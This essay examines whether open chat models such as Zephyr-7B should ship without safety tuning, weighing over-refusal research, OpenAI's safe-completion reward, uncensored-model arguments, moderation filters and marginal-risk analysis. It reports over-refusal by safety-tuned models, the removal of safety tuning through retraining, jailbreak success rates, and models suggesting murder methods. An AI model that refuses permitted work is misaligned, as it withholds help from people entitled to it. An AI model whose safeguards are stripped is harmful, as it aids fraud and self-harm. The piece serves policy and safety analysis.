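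In the same test, a safety system prompt did not help the baseline, which avoided undesirable content four times with the prompt and five times without it. Vidgen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a safety system prompt greatly improved Zephyr-7B-β. The prompts were worded differently, and the numbers here are too small to show whether the results really conflict.

Tunstall and his colleagues did much of the future work they had promised, publishing a method, datasets and trained models that other developers could use. They did not measure how the same treatment would affect Zephyr-7B-β, so what that model would have lost by being made safer remains unknown. Still, the short interval suggests that time and priorities were the main obstacles in October 2023.

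### Newer evidence on the trade-off

Later researchers have also found that safety training does little harm to standard benchmark scores, and that its main drawback is again that models refuse requests they should answer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, put refusals and explanations of harm into the text from which a 1.7B model first learned language. Attempts to elicit harmful output then succeeded about 8% of the time, down from 38.8%. The model did no worse on standard benchmarks, but it refused somewhat too often. The H4 team could not have used this approach because it started from a base model that Mistral had already trained.

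OpenAI tackled the excess refusals directly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that earlier safety tuning taught models to classify a request as acceptable or not, and then to comply fully or refuse. This works badly for a question about, say, car theft, which could come from a worried owner or a thief. Their alternative judges the response instead of the request. During training, each response $i$ earns the reward

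$$
r_i = h_i \cdot s_i
$$

where $h_i$ is its helpfulness and $s_i$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed guide to stealing cars might have a helpfulness of 1 but a safety of 0, and so earn nothing. A bare refusal might be perfectly safe but have a helpfulness of only 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview of common methods of theft, with advice on protecting a car, might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and earn 0.7. The model therefore learns to look for the most useful response that is still safe.

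To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the type of safety tuning. Human reviewers compared their responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's response more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's safety policy, so they were not simply checking whether responses complied with it.

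Both models had safety tuning, so the study can't show how much helpfulness a developer gives up by adding it to a model like Zephyr. It does show that a model can recover much of the helpfulness lost to blunt refusals without becoming less safe. OpenAI's version needs reinforcement learning and two trained reward models, a more complex process than Zephyr's. But the scoring rule would also work with a dataset like UltraFeedback. GPT-4 could score each response for safety as well as helpfulness, and developers could use the product of the two scores to decide which response to label "chosen". Yuan and colleagues did not try this, and the result would depend on how well GPT-4 judged harm.

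## Should open chat models be released without safety tuning?

The H4 team could probably have made Zephyr safer with a few weeks' work, though the model would then have refused some requests unnecessarily. Whether the team should have done so is a narrower question than whether developers should publish model weights. Developers can do both, as Meta did when it safety-tuned Llama2-Chat and then released its weights. Several common arguments for releasing models like Zephyr are arguments for open weights, and they apply equally well to an open model that refuses to write scam messages.

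### Letting users set the limits

Eric Hartford defended chat models without safety tuning in *Uncensored Models* (2023). He retrains popular chat models on data from which he has removed as many refusals as possible, and publishes the results. He argued that models trained on ChatGPT's output inherit its limits, which reflect American popular culture and OpenAI's politics, and that other countries, religions and political parties should be able to choose their own limits.

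Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give a more measured version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that a closed model's developer alone decides what it may say, while anyone building on an open model can change its behaviour. The Zephyr team thanked one of the co-authors, Yacine Jernite, for advice on responsible releases.

This is a good argument for open weights, but a weak one for leaving out safety tuning. People who dislike an open model's limits can retrain it. Cultures differ over blasphemy, sex and politics, but few want a chatbot that helps strangers steal bank details. A developer could tune a model to refuse requests like that and let users decide how it handles the disputed subjects.

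Hartford also argued that alignment "interferes with valid use cases", the same words Panter used to report Tunstall's talk. Like Tunstall, he gave an example from fiction, a novel with murderous characters. Here the complaint is strong, because exaggerated safety is a real problem, but it's a reason to tune more carefully, as OpenAI did with safe completions.

Hartford also argues from ownership that a program on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster and his car do. That explains why he should be free to modify a model, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to supply one that is already compliant. A scam message also harms someone other than the computer's owner. He answers that users are responsible for what they do with the output, as they are with a knife or a lighter.

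His last argument, a technical one, is that developers who want to add their own limits need to start from a model without any. They don't strictly need one, since Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples during ordinary instruction training. But a chat model without safety tuning is a convenient starting point, as the H4 team's constitutional AI work showed.

Hartford conceded that popular, public-facing chatbots should resist dangerous questions. So his argument supports making untuned models available to people who seek them out, but not leaving the default version of a widely promoted chat model untuned.

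### Putting the safeguards in the application

A developer can also argue that safeguards belong in the finished product. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), Mistral AI said that people building applications on open weights could "customise the guardrails and the editorial tone they desire". This makes practical sense because a homework helper for children and a tool for crime novelists need different limits. A separate filter is also easier to update than the model.

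Mistral AI stated in its launch post for Mistral 7B that the chat version had no moderation mechanism and that it hoped to work on guardrails with the community. More than a year later, it released a filter for developers that sorts text into nine categories. In the announcement, *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), the company called such system-level guardrails "critical to protecting downstream deployments". In the meantime, developers could use other services, such as OpenAI's moderation service, but Bianchi and colleagues, who used it to score responses, warned that it gave only an approximate estimate of harm.

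Better tools have since become available. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight classifiers that judge text against a written policy. *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the smaller one has an F1 score of 82.9% on a moderation test and 79.9% on a set of toxic chats. (F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of flagged items that are harmful.) OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the new classifiers can be slow and expensive to run.

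The argument's weakness is that it depends on somebody adding the filter, and by its own account even the H4 team did not add one. It is hard to establish how many other deployers do without one because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the developer of an open model normally can't see how people use it. They also found no settled norms for dividing responsibility for safety between developers and users, so safety could be neglected if each side assumes the other will handle it.

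Safety tuning is still useful alongside a filter, because a tuned model that usually declines harmful requests leaves fewer harmful responses for the filter to catch. Tuning also offers some protection where there is no filter.

### Research

Some research requires a model without safety measures. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2022 project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Safety researchers also need such models as a baseline for measuring the effect of a safety method.

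But a developer can publish a separately labelled version without safety tuning alongside a tuned model, and researchers can use that version. Releasing more than the final model helps research. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) could compare successive training stages only for the OLMo series of open models, because most developers do not release intermediate versions.

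### How much a small model adds

Open-source advocates often reply to safety concerns by saying that a language model only repeats what is already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a question that researchers can investigate. They define marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models bring, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. To estimate it, an analyst works through six steps:

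1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Zephyr's scam message could help a fraudster who wants text to send to victims. Fraudsters were already writing such messages, and spam filters work on them whether a person or a machine wrote them. Mistral 7B Instruct, which was already available when Zephyr came out, gave unsafe responses at least as often. Zephyr's marginal risk was therefore probably small. It might have saved a fraudster some time, particularly one who wrote poor English, but there is no evidence that it made fraud more common.

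The result depends heavily on the type of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and defences were poor. Six of seven earlier misuse studies they assessed had not completed all the steps. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that these six had not demonstrated the added risk but were not necessarily wrong.

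How much risk Zephyr added also depends on the comparison. It added little beyond what Mistral 7B Instruct had already made available. The more relevant alternative is a safety-tuned Zephyr, and compared with that, the released model did add some risk, in return for a benefit that the H4 team never measured. Always comparing a new model with the last one creates another problem. If 50 developers each release a model without safety tuning, all but the first can truthfully say that such models were already available.

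Marginal risk also covers only deliberate misuse. Some of Zephyr's unsafe responses were to prompts about suicide and self-harm, where the person at risk may be the user. The availability of the same information online is less reassuring in such cases, because search engines can also direct people to help. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* compared Mistral 7B with Google on a question about killing one's wife. Google's first result was a domestic violence hotline, while the model suggested methods.

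### Capable models and defaults

Bianchi and colleagues make the main argument against releasing models without safety tuning. They argue that if developers ignore safety while teaching a model to follow instructions, it becomes easier to get harmful output from the model as it gets better at following them.

The Zephyr results fit this argument only partly. The beta model was more helpful and less safe than alpha, but it was also more helpful than Mistral 7B Instruct and, if anything, safer, perhaps because of the refusals it inherited. The argument is more convincing about the quality of harmful responses than about their number, because a wrongdoer gains more from a fluent, well-planned response than from a clumsy one.

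The usual objection is that safety tuning an open model is futile, because anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar largely accept this in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They consider tuning pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, and they would rather strengthen the targets of attacks, such as social media and software. Many users don't have to remove the tuning themselves. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face and describes a growing number of modified models that no longer refuse.

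However, Narayanan and colleagues also credit tuning with making chatbots fit for public use. Before tuning, language models tended to produce offensive stereotypes even when nobody asked for them. In 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica within days because it often wrote biased nonsense. Tuning also deters casual misuse, such as a teenager generating dozens of bullying messages, because most people lack the time or skill to modify a model.

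Suppose 1,000 people build something on an open chat model, and ten of them intend harm. Safety tuning may barely slow those ten, but the other 990 will mostly keep the model's default behaviour and pass it on to everyone who uses what they build. So although safety tuning is too easy to remove to be relied on against criminals, that is a poor reason to leave it out. The ease of removal also weakens Hartford's case for untuned defaults, since people who want an uncensored model can already get one.

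### Is a warning enough?

Tunstall and his co-authors were more open about what they had left out than some of their contemporaries. According to 404 Media, Mistral added the statement about moderation to its website only after the safety researcher Paul Röttger had posted examples of its model's responses. Röttger, a co-author of *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, told the site that his main objection was Mistral's silence about safety. He thought a well-funded company releasing a model for wide use had a responsibility to be open about safety "or lack thereof". Zephyr-7B-α came out two weeks after Mistral's release, with a warning on its model card.

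Other open models released in 2023 ranged from the safety-tuned Llama2-Chat to Hartford's models, which had "Uncensored" in their names. Public attention was mostly on performance. In June, Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that people discussed open models' abilities entirely in terms of helpfulness (*Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap*, 2023). He later co-authored the Zephyr paper, so at least one member of the team had thought about the harmlessness gap before helping to build a model that had it.

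A warning helps a conscientious developer choose a model. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that developers of open models state which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to others. Zephyr's card partly did this by naming what was missing, but a deployer would also have needed to know how often the model complied with harmful requests and which safeguards to add before offering it to the public.

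Nobody was required to follow the warning on Zephyr's model card. A stricter licence would have helped only a little, because restrictions on use are hard to enforce and malicious users can ignore them. A warning can help a careful deployer decide how to use a model, but it can't protect users if the deployer ignores it. People who used Zephyr through someone else's application may never have seen the card.

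### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose AI models since August 2025. It exempts open models from some duties, but their developers must still publish a summary of the training data under Article 53(1)(d). Hugging Face produced one for SmolLM3, a small open model it released in 2025. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin rated the summary highly for disclosing public data sources, but found moderate problems with its clarity, consistency and accuracy.

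A data summary tells a deployer little about how a model responds to a dangerous request. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks only if their models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. For SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, this gives

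$$
6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (11 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2 \times 10^{23},
$$

about a fiftieth of the threshold. A 7B model would need around 240 trillion tokens to reach it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models would therefore ask the developer of a small chat model for documentation, but not for safety tuning.

A US executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight development. Neither the order nor the plan made safety tuning a condition of release.

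### Later releases

Tunstall and his colleagues did not safety-tune all their later models. In April 2024, two months after the constitutional AI recipe, Hugging Face released Zephyr ORPO 141B with Argilla and the Korean university KAIST. It was about 20 times the size of the original Zephyr, and the team built it to test a training method called ORPO at large scale. Hugging Face states on the model card that the model had not been aligned "for safety within the RLHF phase", the wording Lambert had introduced for Zephyr-7B-β. By then the team had its own safety data and method, so the difficulty of curating data no longer explains the omission well. The model's experimental purpose may explain it better.

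SmolLM3 is harder to classify. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* summarizes the model by its size, reasoning modes, languages and the length of text it can handle. The summary doesn't mention safety, but that doesn't show that the team left it out of the training. Hugging Face published the exact data mixtures, so outsiders can look for refusals and safety examples. This kind of openness is more useful than a general warning.

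Safety tuning has become normal for prominent open-weight models, including those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Dai and Patel treat Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B as safety-aligned, but note that the four differ in their baseline susceptibility to harmful requests. A deployer therefore needs test results for the particular model, even a safety-tuned one.

### From a 7B model to the open models of 2026

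The claim that an open model adds little was easier to defend for Zephyr than it is for later open models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in 2026 that open-weight models had become extremely useful for offensive cyber operations. It cited an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released that January. The evaluators found the model competitive with the leading closed models of the previous two months on structured security tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

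In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked increase since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks search quickly and exhaustively and cost little to run at scale.

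In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of vulnerability detection to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for it, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Those assumptions now look doubtful. David Chismon, a co-author of the NCSC post, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

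The NCSC's evidence is still a limited argument for safety tuning. The agency said that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Resold access to closed models was also part of the problem. Many of the frameworks began as tools for testing an organization's own defences, so a model that refused all such work would also hamper defenders. The attackers are also determined users, and Narayanan and colleagues expect safety tuning to fail against such users.

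Developers cannot recall model weights once they are released, so for the most capable open models they need to consider whether to release the weights at all, as well as how to tune them. To decide, they need to test what a model can do once somebody has removed its safeguards. For a model of Zephyr's ability, the risk from determined attackers was small with or without safety tuning, and the stronger reason to tune it was to protect ordinary users.
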